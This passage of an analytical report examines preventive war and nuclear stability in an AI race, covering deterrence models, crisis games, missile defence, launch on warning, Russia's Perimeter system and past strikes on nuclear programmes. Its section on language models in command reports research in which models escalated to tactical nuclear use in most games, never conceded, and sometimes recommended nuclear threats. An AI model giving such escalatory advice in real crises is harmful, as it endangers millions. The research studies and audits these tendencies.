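Preparation looks much better under this kind of doubt. With the same invented figures as before, preparation adds 2 to A's losses and cuts the risk by three-quarters if it works. Even if A puts the danger at only 4 per cent, preparation would reduce its expected loss by about 3, more than the 2 it adds. At 53 per cent, A's total expected loss would be about 15 with preparation, compared with 19 for the strong strike. The strike becomes the better choice only if A puts the danger above 68 per cent. That threshold falls if preparation is likely to fail,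 but A would still need to be far surer of the danger from B's AI to justify an attack than to justify hiding its submarines better.

### What leaders would have to believe

Leaders' beliefs also matter a great deal in RAND's main study of preventive attack over AI. Burdette and Demelash built a framework of variables that raise or lower the pressure for a preventive war and applied it to three scenarios. They think a leader would need to hold demanding beliefs about five things: how large the shift in power will be, whether it will last, how hostile the rival is, whether force can stop the shift, and how much wider the war might become.

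The leader would need to be pessimistic about the first three judgements and optimistic about the last two. That combination is fairly unusual, which helps to explain why they consider war unlikely. If, for illustration, a leader had a 40 per cent chance of reaching each of the five judgements independently, the chance of reaching all five would be about 1 per cent. But the judgements are probably linked. A leader who thinks AI will transform warfare may believe both that B's lead will be permanent and that B will use it ruthlessly, and may even be more confident in an attack if A's own AI helped to plan it.

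They found that a state is more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. In that case the leading state, B, would have to judge how close A was to catching up, and it may find A's laboratories no easier to assess than A finds B's. A might hide its progress out of fear of an attack. B could then mistake a struggling programme for a successful secret one.

Clark sees a dilemma for people who advise governments. If war becomes likelier when leaders believe in powerful AI, an adviser who explains the technology well might make an attack more likely. Keeping leaders ignorant hardly seems safer, because they would then first face the problem in a crisis. Beliefs about AI can also change quickly. Mowshowitz reports that the METR assessment led many readers to expect faster progress, although the public could not examine most of its strongest evidence.

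Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro's *Known Unknowns* (2014) offers a more general theory of uncertainty and preventive war. In their model, a state decides whether to build a new weapon and its rival decides whether to attack first. Peace holds if the rival can see everything, because the state knows that trying to arm would bring an attack. But if the rival might miss the weapon, the state is tempted to build it in secret and reveal it only once it is finished. The rival knows this, so it may attack on suspicion.

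In their model, the more effective a preventive attack is, the more likely it is to hit a state that has not armed, because an effective threat discourages most states from arming and so more of the suspects are innocent. Their example was the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Applied to AI, the model suggests that if A had a very effective way to wreck data centres, B would have less reason to develop a plan to disarm A. But to deter B, A would have to be willing to attack on weak evidence.

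Many models leave out disagreement between rivals about how far apart they are in AI. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) describes two countries that each choose between normal and accelerated development, with the same information and the same view of the benefits and risks. Even then, each may race although both would be better off slowing down together. A and B would face the same dilemma and would also disagree about the size of the gap between them.

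More information would not necessarily make a race safer, though. In a 2016 model, Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman found that AI teams can take more risks with safety as they learn more about one another's progress, because a team that knows it is slightly behind has a strong reason to cut corners. Their model is about accidents, not attacks, but A might feel a similar pressure if it learned exactly how little time it had left.

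### People in simulated crises

*Algorithmic Stability*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, criticised researchers for hardly testing their arguments about AI and unstable deterrence. Researchers can put people in an invented nuclear crisis and vary what they know, though no experiment can reproduce a real one.

The closest test of A's dilemma was a crisis game involving cyber weapons, which Jacquelyn Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer described in *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023). Its 580 players acted as leaders advising or running a fictional nuclear-armed state. The researchers varied whether each group had a cyber exploit for breaking into the rival's nuclear command system, and whether it knew of a similar weakness in its own. This let them compare frightened players with confident ones.

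Players who feared for their own command system did not rush to use nuclear weapons, and their uncertainty created no immediate incentive to strike first with them. Some gave lower commanders launch authority in advance or automated part of the response. Confidence led players with an exploit to attack the rival's nuclear forces more aggressively. Schneider and her colleagues call this the greater danger, with automation second.

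The players who resembled A mostly chose to strengthen their defences or to automate, while those who resembled B were more inclined to strike. This fits the historical cases better than the theory that fear leads directly to pre-emption. It also makes B's overconfidence a separate problem, because B's leaders could start a campaign trusting a cyber exploit that might fail when used.

The result is a limited guide to how A would behave. The players faced a weakness in one part of their deterrent, whereas A might fear losing its submarines, launchers and command system together. The players also had a few hours and nothing at stake, while A's leaders might have years to worry. Because the study measured average behaviour, it cannot rule out that an unusually frightened leader would act differently.

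Two sides can badly misread each other even when both have experts present. Swaine (2026), in *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability*, recalls another simulation, a private Chinese-American crisis exercise that he helped to organise. The American team thought it was signalling restraint, and the Chinese team saw preparations for combat. One exercise proves little, but this misunderstanding arose over ordinary military moves, without either side having to interpret a secret algorithm.

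### Language models in command

Researchers have also replaced the human players with language models, which lets them run many more games. Kenneth Payne of King's College London published the most elaborate of these studies, *AI Arms and Influence*, in February 2026. He had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead fictional nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games and each model also played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

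On each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. Both sides chose at the same time, from about 30 options that ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear attack. Occasionally, a random accident made a chosen action more aggressive, and only the side responsible knew it was an accident. In a companion essay, *Shall we play a game?*, Payne (2026) explains that he wanted to learn why the models acted as they did, as well as what they chose.

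In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) report that at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games, or 20 of 21. Large strategic attacks were rare. Threats more often made the opponent escalate than give way, and conflict grew faster when both sides treated each other's threats as credible. No model withdrew or made a concession, although some reduced the level of violence. One model was willing to strike first when it judged itself vulnerable, which is the behaviour A and B would have most reason to fear in each other.

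Deadlines changed the results a lot. Claude Sonnet 4 won every open-ended game against the other models but only a third of the games with a time limit. GPT-5.2 won none of its open-ended games but three-quarters of those with a deadline. If real leaders behaved similarly, A would be more dangerous when it thought it had six months left than when it expected a slow decline. But each model played only 12 games against the others, so a few different results would change these win rates a lot.

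League and Dawson then ran a game in which AI players managed a border dispute between two nuclear powers, Red and Blue. When the players set their own goals, they avoided war, although they carried out some nuclear demonstrations. When the researchers gave Red more tactical nuclear weapons, the players again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. The players used nuclear weapons only when the researchers ordered Red to settle the dispute on its own terms.

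League and Dawson suggest that the aim of the game may matter more than the character of the model. Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie had offered a different explanation: language models learn from writing about nuclear strategy in which threats and coercion are far more common than de-escalation. A few runs of three games are too little evidence to choose between these explanations. League and Dawson also let their players write their own moves, while Payne gave his a list, and they admit they do not know which difference mattered. But all of Payne's games produced a winner, usually by knockout, so his players may have had little reason to settle for a draw.

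The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark, published in August 2026, asked AI models for advice instead of having them compete. Jensen and colleagues wrote 151 scenarios and varied the country in the leading role. They gave eight models 9,514 prompts, five times each, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the 76 escalation scenarios, two of the five options were threatening to use nuclear weapons and using them.

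The share of answers that chose either nuclear option ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of GLM's were threats. Gemini recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9 per cent of its answers, but it was also the model most likely to recommend no escalation. These figures are far below Payne's 95 per cent, but the two studies measured different things. A model that recommends a nuclear strike in one answer out of fifty could still recommend one at some point in a game with many turns.

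The researchers also added sentences stating that the situation threatened the country's survival and that a nuclear strike was a possible response. Three of the eight models then chose nuclear options more often. The first sentence is a small-scale securitising move, but the experiment cannot separate its effect from that of the second. Seven of the models chose nuclear options most often when the country was North Korea. This might reflect a reasonable view of a weak state's position or a prejudice learned in training, and the benchmark cannot show which.

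Only some of these studies let the players do what A is most likely to consider:

| Study | Players | Strengthened | Automated | Struck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schneider and colleagues | 580 people | Some changed how they controlled their weapons | Yes, when their command system was vulnerable | More aggressive attacks on nuclear forces when they had an exploit, but no rush to nuclear pre-emption |
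| *AI Arms and Influence* | Three language models | Options were moves within a crisis | Not tested | Tactical nuclear use in 95% of games |
| League and Dawson | AI players | Nuclear demonstrations in one version | Not tested | Only when Red had orders to win |
| Jensen and colleagues | Eight language models | Not an option in the escalation scenarios | Not an option | Nuclear threats fairly common, nuclear use rare |

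An earlier study by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues, summarised by Jensen and colleagues, did allow for a build-up. Most of its models escalated, and some entered arms races that in rare cases ended in nuclear war. For those models, strengthening and striking were stages of the same process. A's leaders may hope to strengthen their defences without striking, but B's reaction could lead them to strike.

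### From the simulation to the cabinet room

None of these models predicts how a president would behave. *AI Arms and Influence* reports that when Max Lamparth and colleagues gave national security experts and language models the same American-Chinese crisis, the models were more aggressive than the experts. The models' responses also depended heavily on how the researchers described the scenario. A language model has no family in the target area and no memory of a false alarm. Human players are an imperfect guide too. League and Dawson note that wargames bias players towards action, because people who give up their time to play want to do something.

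The models' advice is also unstable. In the benchmark, all five answers to the same escalation prompt agreed only 43 per cent of the time. Another study found that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English. Results like these don't justify general claims about "what AI would do" in a nuclear crisis.

Developers have already replaced many of the models. OpenAI has released GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra since GPT-5.2, which appears in both Payne's games and the benchmark. Anthropic has released several models since Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5. Newer models may be more cautious or better at winning, and nobody can tell which from the old scores. The methods will stay useful longer than the scores, especially repeating each question and changing one condition at a time.

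Matlin (2026), in *Position*, argues that language-model wargames should be kept out of military planning and crisis response unless their designers can produce a safety case that others can audit. In an open-ended game, a language model may decide both what a player attempts and what happens as a result, so the game can treat the model's errors as facts. If the model assumed that B's AI could find every submarine, A's simulated leaders would be responding to a capability that nobody had shown to exist, and a general reading the results might not notice. Matlin thinks such games are useful for testing AI systems that might influence decisions.

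That job may be urgent. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have promised in some form that people will control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but Jensen and colleagues point out that language models may still shape the assessments and options those people receive. A's leaders could well ask an AI system how dangerous B's AI had become. If it recommended a nuclear threat, they should repeat the question four more times, with the options in a different order, to see whether the recommendation changed.

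## Whether building up calms or alarms the rival

If A's leaders strengthen their forces instead of attacking, B's leaders have to work out what A is preparing for, and they may get it wrong. In 1950 the political scientist John Herz called this problem the security dilemma. A state that arms to make itself safer can make its rivals less safe, and their response can leave everyone worse off even though nobody wanted a war.

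Robert Jervis explained in 1978 that the security dilemma is mild when defending is easier than attacking and states can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones, and severe when neither is true. AI makes weapons harder to tell apart, because B's satellites cannot show what a program is for. *Waltzing into uncertainty* (Zatsepina, 2026) gives the example of AI for command and control, which one state may develop for defence and another may see as an offensive threat.

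### What B would see

A can buy more submarines without frightening B very much if it keeps them far from B's coast. A submarine hidden in mid-ocean can destroy B's cities in retaliation but does little to help A disarm B. Modern submarine missiles are accurate enough to hit silos, however, and if fired from close to B's coast they might arrive in about ten minutes, too soon for B's leaders to react.

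Decoys cannot hurt anyone, but B may count them as real. If A has 50 launchers and 450 convincing dummies, a cautious planner in B has to allow for 500. A could avoid this by announcing how many real launchers it has without saying where they are, but this would work only if B believed the number.

Silos raise the same difficulty. In 2021 American researchers studying satellite pictures found that China was building about 300 of them in its northern deserts. China might have meant to fill them all, which would have greatly enlarged its arsenal. Or it might have meant only to protect its arsenal by moving a few missiles among the silos, so that an attacker would have to aim at every one. The silos would have looked the same under either plan.

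More accurate warheads are much more alarming. A needs great accuracy to destroy missiles in silos, but not to retaliate against cities or airfields, and silos are worth attacking only while the missiles are still inside. A might truthfully say that accuracy lets it use smaller warheads and kill fewer civilians, but B could not rely on that. By contrast, the spare data-centre capacity in Frelinger and Mueller's Rideout strategy would not threaten B's missiles.

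### The evidence from missile defence

Interceptors cannot destroy a city, but they could stop the few missiles B had left after a first strike by A. Suppose B wants to be able to land 100 warheads on A and expects a fifth of its arsenal to survive a first strike. If A has no interceptors, B needs 500 warheads. If A's interceptors can stop 100, B needs 200 survivors and must double its arsenal to 1,000.

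B could instead hide its forces better. If two-fifths of them survived, 500 warheads would be enough again, and A would have less reason to build up in turn.

The United States and the Soviet Union avoided this kind of race for 30 years under the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. President George W. Bush announced in December 2001 that the United States would leave the treaty, and the withdrawal took effect the following June. His government wanted defences against small attacks from countries such as North Korea and Iran. Vladimir Putin called the decision a mistake but said it did not threaten Russia's security. In March 2018 he presented several new nuclear weapons, including the Poseidon torpedo, a nuclear-powered cruise missile and a hypersonic glider, and described them as Russia's answer to the American withdrawal.

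The security dilemma explains much of this, but Russia could already overwhelm the 44 American interceptors many times over and was guarding against what the United States might build later. Work on the glider also goes back to the 1980s, when the treaty was still in force and the Soviet Union was worried about Ronald Reagan's plans for a shield in space. Prestige probably mattered too, since Putin showed the weapons to the public two weeks before an election.

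Poseidon then gave Americans a new reason for fear. Horowitz (2026) writes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that the weapon could in theory wait for years near the American coast, though he reports disagreement about whether it exists and how close it is to deployment. Putin announced a successful test in October 2025.

China is a harder case. Henrik Hiim, Taylor Fravel and Magnus Langset Trøan, who study Chinese strategy, trace its nuclear build-up largely to fear of American missile defences, precise conventional missiles and smaller nuclear weapons. Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment puts more weight on politics. He thinks China's leaders believe a larger arsenal will make the United States treat China with more respect and accept its rise.

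The timing does not settle the dispute. The United States left the treaty in 2002, but China's rapid expansion became visible only around 2020, so missile defence cannot be the whole explanation. China might have needed those years to become rich enough to respond, or its leaders' ambitions might have changed. The size of the arsenal would be better evidence. If China mainly fears a first strike, it should slow down once it has enough hard-to-find weapons. If it wants status, it has a reason to keep building until it approaches the American and Russian totals.

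### The build-ups of 2025 and 2026

President Donald Trump ordered Golden Dome in January 2025, in his first week back in office. He gave an initial price of $175 billion and expected it to be fully operational before his term ends in January 2029, according to Associated Press' *Trump’s proposed Golden Dome estimated to cost $1.2 trillion* (2026). In May 2026 the nonpartisan Congressional Budget Office estimated that it would cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years. DefenseScoop (2026) compares this with the $185 billion already budgeted.

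The CBO had to create its own design because the administration had not published one. As SpacePolicyOnline's *CBO Estimates Golden Dome at $1.2 Trillion, Space-Based Interceptors Biggest Cost* explains, that design includes 7,800 satellites costing about $720 billion over 20 years. They have to fly low enough to reach a missile within three to five minutes, where drag from the thin air gradually lowers their orbits. Each would last about five years, so the United States would have to launch nearly 1,600 replacements a year to maintain the shield. Even then, the system would probably fail to stop an all-out attack, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s Golden Dome Shield to Cost $1.2 Trillion, Watchdog Says* (2026).

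Golden Dome may never be built on that scale. Lawrence (2026), in *Appropriators slash Trump's $17B Golden Dome request in draft bill*, reports that a Republican-led committee cut the programme's funding in November. Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Faces Budget Uncertainty Amid Growth* reports that the head of the programme has warned it would probably end without additional money. But Chinese and Russian planners cannot wait for Congress to decide, because their own missiles take years to build. They have to prepare for a shield that might not exist, and the United States will then have to deal with the missiles they build.

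According to *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026), China has roughly 600 warheads and is on course to have about 1,500 by 2035. That would mean adding about 100 a year. Golden Dome cannot have started this expansion, which was under way several years before Trump's order, but it could affect how many warheads China ends up with.

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, allowed each country 1,550 deployed warheads until it expired in February 2026. Russia had already suspended its participation in 2023, which left the two sides with much less information about each other. Both could load stored warheads onto existing missiles, so each now has to guess how quickly the other might do so.

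| Change | Latest figures | Main public reasons | Was AI one of them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golden Dome | $185 billion budgeted, $1.2 trillion in the CBO's estimate | Growing threat from missiles and other attacks through the air | No |
| China's build-up | About 600 warheads, perhaps 1,500 by 2035 | China says only that it keeps the minimum it needs for its security | No |
| France's planned increase | About 290 warheads before the increase, with no published target | Russia, and the security of Europe | No |
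| End of New START | Limit of 1,550 deployed warheads each no longer applies | Russia blamed Western support for Ukraine when it suspended participation | No |

These changes are therefore evidence about how nuclear powers respond to one another, but they do not show that fear of AI has started an arms race. Governments' private motives could be different, because a government that thought AI had exposed its submarines would have a strong reason not to say so.

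### Launch on warning

Missiles and submarines are expensive, and A may not have years to wait for them. It could instead adopt launch on warning, so that B's warheads would hit empty silos. This requires satellites, radars and well-rehearsed procedures, but no new missiles. The US Defense Department believes that China is moving part of its force towards this posture.

The difficulty is time. A long-range missile takes about half an hour to arrive, and A would use much of that confirming the launch and reaching its leader. The leader might then have ten minutes or less to make an irreversible decision.

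On 26 September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system falsely reported that American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, decided that the computer was wrong and reported a malfunction instead of an attack. If he had passed on the warning, his superiors would have had only minutes to work out that it was false.

An invented example shows how much can depend on people like Petrov. Suppose A's system produces one convincing false alarm every ten years on average, and A's officers and leaders recognise 99 out of 100 as false. The chance of a mistaken launch is then about 5 per cent over 50 years. If A rushes the procedure and they recognise only 90 out of 100, the chance rises to about 40 per cent. If B has false alarms at the same rate and responds by rushing its own procedure in the same way, the chance that at least one of them fires by mistake is about 63 per cent.

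AI could raise or lower these numbers. Software that recognised a launch sooner would give leaders more time to think, Horowitz explains. But engineers would have to train it on simulated attacks, because there are no real ones to learn from, and an enemy might find a way to fool it. He also worries about automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine over one's own judgement, which might lead a future Petrov to accept a false alarm.

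### The Soviet "dead hand"

Launch on warning does not help if an attack kills the leaders before they can give an order. The Soviet Union built Perimeter, its "dead hand", for that case. According to *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026), once someone had activated the system, it monitored radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one, it checked whether it could still communicate with the Soviet leadership. If it could not, the leaders were presumed dead, and launch authority passed to a lower-ranking officer in a protected bunker. According to most accounts, special rockets would then have broadcast the launch order, although Horowitz notes disagreement about how the system worked and whether it was ever fully deployed.

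Perimeter was in one way safer than launch on warning, because it required actual explosions and a false radar signal could not set it off. Soviet leaders who trusted it could also ignore a doubtful warning, because they knew their country would retaliate even if the warning was real and they were killed. A person still made the final decision. Without that person, a fully automatic version might mistake a single terrorist bomb combined with a communications failure for the start of a war.

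The Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret, so it could not deter an American attack. To deter B with a similar system, A would have to tell B about it. B might then decide not to attack, but it would also have to live with the risk of the system destroying it by mistake.

The American strategists Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argue that fast and stealthy new weapons leave a president too little time to respond, and that the United States may need its own "dead hand", an automated system based on AI.

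### Threats made by a machine

A state could also use an automated system to deter others from responding to its aggression. Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz tested this in three experiments in Britain. Participants read a scenario in which Russia invades Estonia in 2030 and Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at NATO targets in Britain and elsewhere if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his troops. In one version, Putin controls the weapons himself. In the other, British and American intelligence agencies confirm that he has turned on an AI system that will launch automatically when Russia's sensors detect a NATO attack.

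The table gives the effect of the automated threat compared with the ordinary one.

| Participants | Expected Russia to carry out the threat | Willing to defy the threat | Expected nuclear use by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, September 2023 | 12 percentage points higher | Lower: strong opposition rose from 11 to 20 per cent | 13 points higher |
| About 1,060 members of the public, February 2024 | Higher | No significant difference | Higher |
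| 117 Members of Parliament, October 2024 | No significant difference, at about 39 per cent | About 9 points lower | No significant difference |

The second experiment used milder wording that left out the statement that a computer, instead of Putin, would make the final decision. The politicians read both versions of the threat in random order, because there were too few of them to divide into groups.

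The politicians thought Russia was equally likely to carry out either threat, but they were less willing to defy the automated one. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have been less sure of their estimates when a computer was involved, since nobody can bargain with it. They may also have thought that backing down would be easier to justify to voters. There is little direct evidence for either explanation. In the first experiment, more than two-fifths of the public respondents still wanted to defy Russia whichever threat they read.

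The experiments also provide some direct evidence of a security dilemma. An earlier version of the study, Schwartz and Horowitz's *Out of the Loop* (2025), compared both nuclear threats with a vague warning that did not mention nuclear weapons. In the first public sample, the share who thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon rose from 35 to 56 per cent after an explicit threat, and support for defending Estonia with missiles and aircraft fell from 54 to 45 per cent. But the explicit threats also made people more willing to increase military spending significantly and less willing to give up Britain's nuclear weapons, so Russia would gain in the crisis but then face a better-armed Britain.

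Automating the threat did not add to this reaction. Schwartz and Horowitz think people may already have been so alarmed by any nuclear threat that automation could add little. This gives governments less reason for restraint, because one that already plans to make a nuclear threat might provoke little further alarm by automating it.

A wants to deter an attack on itself. Its threat to retaliate is easier to believe than Putin's threat in the story to start a nuclear war over Estonia, so automation might add less to its credibility. The participants also knew for certain that the system was on, whereas B would have to rely on A's word and whatever B's own spies could discover.

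### Whether frightened states take more risks with AI

Horowitz argues that the more confident a government is that it could retaliate after a nuclear attack, the less likely it is to use AI in dangerous ways. A secure state gains little from a machine that reacts quickly but might fail, whereas a state that expects to lose its missiles within minutes may accept that risk.

If he is right, B has a selfish reason to want A's deterrent to be secure, much as Schelling's business partner had a reason to pay for the other's padlock. For example, if B built a new system for tracking A's submarines and A responded by automating its launches, B would be in more danger than before.

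Horowitz notes that American officials have shown little enthusiasm for AI in the most important parts of the nuclear system. In 2016 the general in charge of the country's nuclear bombers said he wanted a crew aboard the new B-21, and in 2022 the Defense Department promised to keep a human "in the loop" for decisions about nuclear use. Russia, he writes, has shown more interest in nuclear weapons without crews. He expects North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, to find automation more tempting than states with safer arsenals do.

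Horowitz does not claim to have proved this. Armed forces have only begun to combine modern AI with nuclear weapons, and he writes that it is hard to make even a weak empirical claim about the effects. Russia is also an awkward example, because it has one of the world's two largest nuclear arsenals and the weakness he points to is in its conventional forces.

The type of government could also explain the pattern. Autocrats often distrust their own soldiers, who might refuse an order or join a coup, and a machine would let them keep control in fewer hands. The United States is both a democracy and fairly confident of its deterrent, while North Korea is neither, so comparing the two cannot show which difference matters.

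China could provide a better test because its form of government is unlikely to change soon, while its arsenal is becoming larger and probably harder to destroy. If Horowitz is right, China should become less interested in risky automation as its confidence in its arsenal grows. If distrust of soldiers matters more, its interest should stay the same or increase. Britain, a democracy that relies entirely on submarines for nuclear deterrence, could provide the opposite test. If a breakthrough made submarines easier to find, Britain's response would show whether a democracy that fears for its arsenal also turns to automation.

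Researchers can already use experiments to test whether vulnerability leads states to automate. In the crisis game run by Schneider and her colleagues, the researchers assigned vulnerable command systems to players, so the players' form of government cannot explain why some of them turned to automation. This result is the best support so far for Horowitz's theory, although the game dealt with hacking, not the loss of a whole arsenal. A follow-up could tell some officials from several countries that their submarines were safe and others that theirs were exposed, then ask which kinds of automation they would approve.

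For any such test, researchers would need to define dangerous automation before they look at the results. Governments have not agreed on a definition. SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI–nuclear nexus* (2025) finds little clarity about what states mean by "human control" or a "human in the loop". According to the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, the major nuclear powers are not discussing how to implement or enforce the principle.

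Security might not be enough to prevent mistakes either. Horowitz writes that people commonly expect too much of a new technology at first, then trust it too little after it disappoints them, and only later judge it accurately. In the first stage, even a confident state might install a bad warning system because its generals believed exaggerated claims about it.

### The same measure in Moscow and Washington

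A measure that looks defensive to everyone in A's capital may not look defensive in B's. Luba Zatsepina, who teaches international relations, uses Russia to show why. The Russian word for deterrence, *sderzhivanie*, is closer to "restraining" or "holding back". The English word suggests a threat to act if the enemy does something, while the Russian idea also covers steps to limit the enemy beforehand. It combines nuclear weapons, conventional missiles, diplomacy and information in one continuous effort.

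Western governments tend to think that deterrence works best when each side knows what the other has and what would provoke it. Russia's official nuclear policy of 2024, by contrast, calls for keeping an enemy unsure of the scale, time and place of any retaliation. A Russian commander who moved missiles without explanation might mean to discourage an attack, while an American analyst might think he was preparing one.

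Openness can also create distrust. Russian military thinkers have long studied "reflexive control", which means shaping the information an opponent receives so that the opponent freely chooses what Russia wants. An officer trained in this tradition might suspect manipulation if a rival suddenly published the number of its decoys or explained why its submarines had left port, even if the information were true.

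Zatsepina expects AI to make such misunderstandings worse. If American programmers built their own idea of deterrence into a system that interpreted Russian movements, it could work as they intended and still misread those movements. A human expert might remember that Russians use the word differently. But she notes that experts also make such mistakes without AI. Some Western analysts assumed that Russia kept small nuclear weapons because the United States had too few of its own to respond in kind. Michael Kofman and Anya Fink, who study Russian strategy, found no such reasoning in Russian doctrine. In their account, Russia expected American restraint because a war in Russia's region would matter less to the United States than to Russia.

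She bases her conceptual argument on official documents, speeches and other scholars' work, and does not show how Russia's armed forces actually use AI. Leaders may also ignore doctrine in a crisis. But the risk she describes could arise even if Russia were not unusually aggressive. Two cautious governments could each take the step they traditionally consider most reassuring, one by publishing details of its forces and the other by keeping silent, and both could become more afraid.

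## What the record of striking first shows

Governments have seldom gone to war because they expected an attack within days, though they often mistake a rival's caution for aggression. In *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* (1995), the political scientist Dan Reiter examined the 67 interstate wars from 1816 to 1980 on a standard academic list. He counted a war as pre-emptive if the attacker struck mainly because it expected the other side to attack very soon. Only three qualified: the First World War, China's entry into the Korean War in 1950, and Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967. He thought leaders usually hold back because attacking first is very damaging politically.

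Three wars in 67 is less than 5 per cent, but that figure doesn't measure how likely a government is to strike first when it fears an imminent attack. To estimate that, Reiter would also have needed to know how often leaders feared such an attack and did nothing. If leaders expected an imminent attack only ten times in those years, they struck first 30 per cent of the time. China's case also weakens the claim that nuclear weapons prevent pre-emptive wars, because China attacked the army of a nuclear power before it had a bomb of its own.

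Preventive wars are harder to count, since nearly every attacker worries about the future to some extent. Estimates for both kinds together range from 19 to 33 per cent of the 79 major wars since Napoleon, depending on the coding rules. The higher figures matter more for A, which fears what B's AI will be able to do in a few years. But most of these attackers had no reason to expect nuclear retaliation.

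### Counting attacks on nuclear programmes

The closest precedent for an attack on an AI project is an attack on a nuclear programme. *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010) collects the known cases from 1941 to 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the nuclear facilities of a country without nuclear weapons. Including the attacks that were considered but abandoned lets researchers study what makes leaders hold back. The data on these cases are less reliable, however, because researchers know about them only where governments have opened their archives or officials have talked.

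States were more likely to attack a nuclear program, or seriously plan to, when they had fought the target before, when the target was a harsh autocracy, and when the two states' foreign policies diverged. The prospect of retaliation or international condemnation made little difference. *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* (Fuhrmann) counts more than a dozen attacks since 1941, most of them during ongoing wars. As of 2012, only two had taken place in peacetime, both by Israel (Fuhrmann and Kreps, *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities*).

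The finding about retaliation is poor evidence about A and B, because none of the targets in the data had nuclear weapons. It also fits poorly with some individual cases. According to Fuhrmann, American leaders held back from bombing China and North Korea partly because of the military costs, and Indian leaders dropped a raid on Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta partly for fear of condemnation. This may be because the statistics combine attacks with serious plans. A leader may worry little about the costs when ordering a plan, but a great deal before approving the attack.

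### Attacks that leaders decided against

Until August 1949 only the United States had atomic bombs, and some American officials wanted to attack before the Soviet Union could build an arsenal. Some support for attacking first continued after that. In 1950 the Navy Secretary, Francis Matthews, said in a speech that the country should be willing to start a war for the sake of peace, and President Truman's government disowned the speech. A secret policy review that year, NSC 68, rejected preventive war because many Americans would find it repugnant and bombing probably would not make the Soviet Union surrender. Eisenhower's government ruled it out again in 1954, despite his worries about the cost of deterrence.

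The documents leave little doubt that both presidents rejected the idea. Their reasons are less clear. There were both moral and practical objections, so nobody can tell whether the moral ones alone would have been enough. On the practical side, the United States had only about 50 bombs in the middle of 1948, and the Soviet army could have overrun much of western Europe in response.

China was a weaker target in the early 1960s, and the American arsenal was far larger. President Kennedy seriously considered an attack, and Fuhrmann lists options ranging from Taiwanese saboteurs to tactical nuclear weapons. William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson reconstructed the debate from declassified papers in 2000. In 1963 Kennedy's envoy sounded out the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, about acting against China, but Khrushchev was not interested. A State Department analyst then argued that a Chinese bomb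 would change the military balance too little to justify the risk, and that a raid would delay the bomb by only a few years. In September 1964, a month before China tested its first bomb, President Johnson's senior advisers agreed that they would rather let the test happen than attack alone and unprovoked.

The American decision about whether to strike China's nuclear programme before its first test is the best documented of its kind. American analysts wrongly expected the first Chinese bomb to use plutonium. It used enriched uranium, so a raid on the supposed plutonium site might not have delayed the test at all.

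In the Soviet-Chinese crisis of 1969, both sides had nuclear weapons. Their troops fought over a river island in March, and in August a Soviet diplomat asked an American official how Washington would react to an attack on China's nuclear sites. China had few ways to hit Soviet cities. Its leaders took the danger seriously enough to leave Beijing in October and put their forces on alert, but they did not strike first. By then the two prime ministers had met, and border talks were about to begin.

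Fuhrmann believes the Soviet Union seriously considered attacking. Other historians suspect it was trying to frighten China into negotiating, which would explain why a diplomat raised the subject so openly. The Soviet records that might settle this remain largely closed, and a well-known account of generals urging a nuclear strike comes from a defector. Soviet leaders had several reasons to hold back, and the evidence does not show which mattered most. These included American disapproval, the prospect of an endless war against a huge army, and the chance that a few Chinese weapons would survive.

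Would-be attackers often looked for a partner first. The United States approached Moscow about China, the Soviet Union asked Washington for help against a South African plant in the 1970s, and India hoped to raid Kahuta together with Israel. None of these attacks took place. A would probably find it even harder to recruit an ally against a nuclear power.

### Osirak

Israel first attacked Iraq's nuclear programme through sabotage. In April 1979 its agents damaged the cores of two reactors in France before they could be shipped to the Osirak site near Baghdad. On 7 June 1981 eight Israeli aircraft destroyed the larger reactor in less than two minutes. Ehud Barak, a former Israeli prime minister, later estimated that Israel had delayed an Iraqi bomb by up to 15 years.

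Reiter, in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*, doubts that the strike delayed Iraq's bomb much. Estimates of how much plutonium the reactor could have made each year were 1 kilogram (the CIA), 2 (the Iraqis), 4 (the French) and 8 (the Israelis). Even an advanced bomb needs about 5 kilograms, so Iraq would have taken between eight months and five years to make enough for its first, if nobody had noticed. But French technicians were there all the time, and making that much plutonium in secret would have required moving highly radioactive rods some 1,200 times. France could have stopped supplying fuel as soon as it found out.

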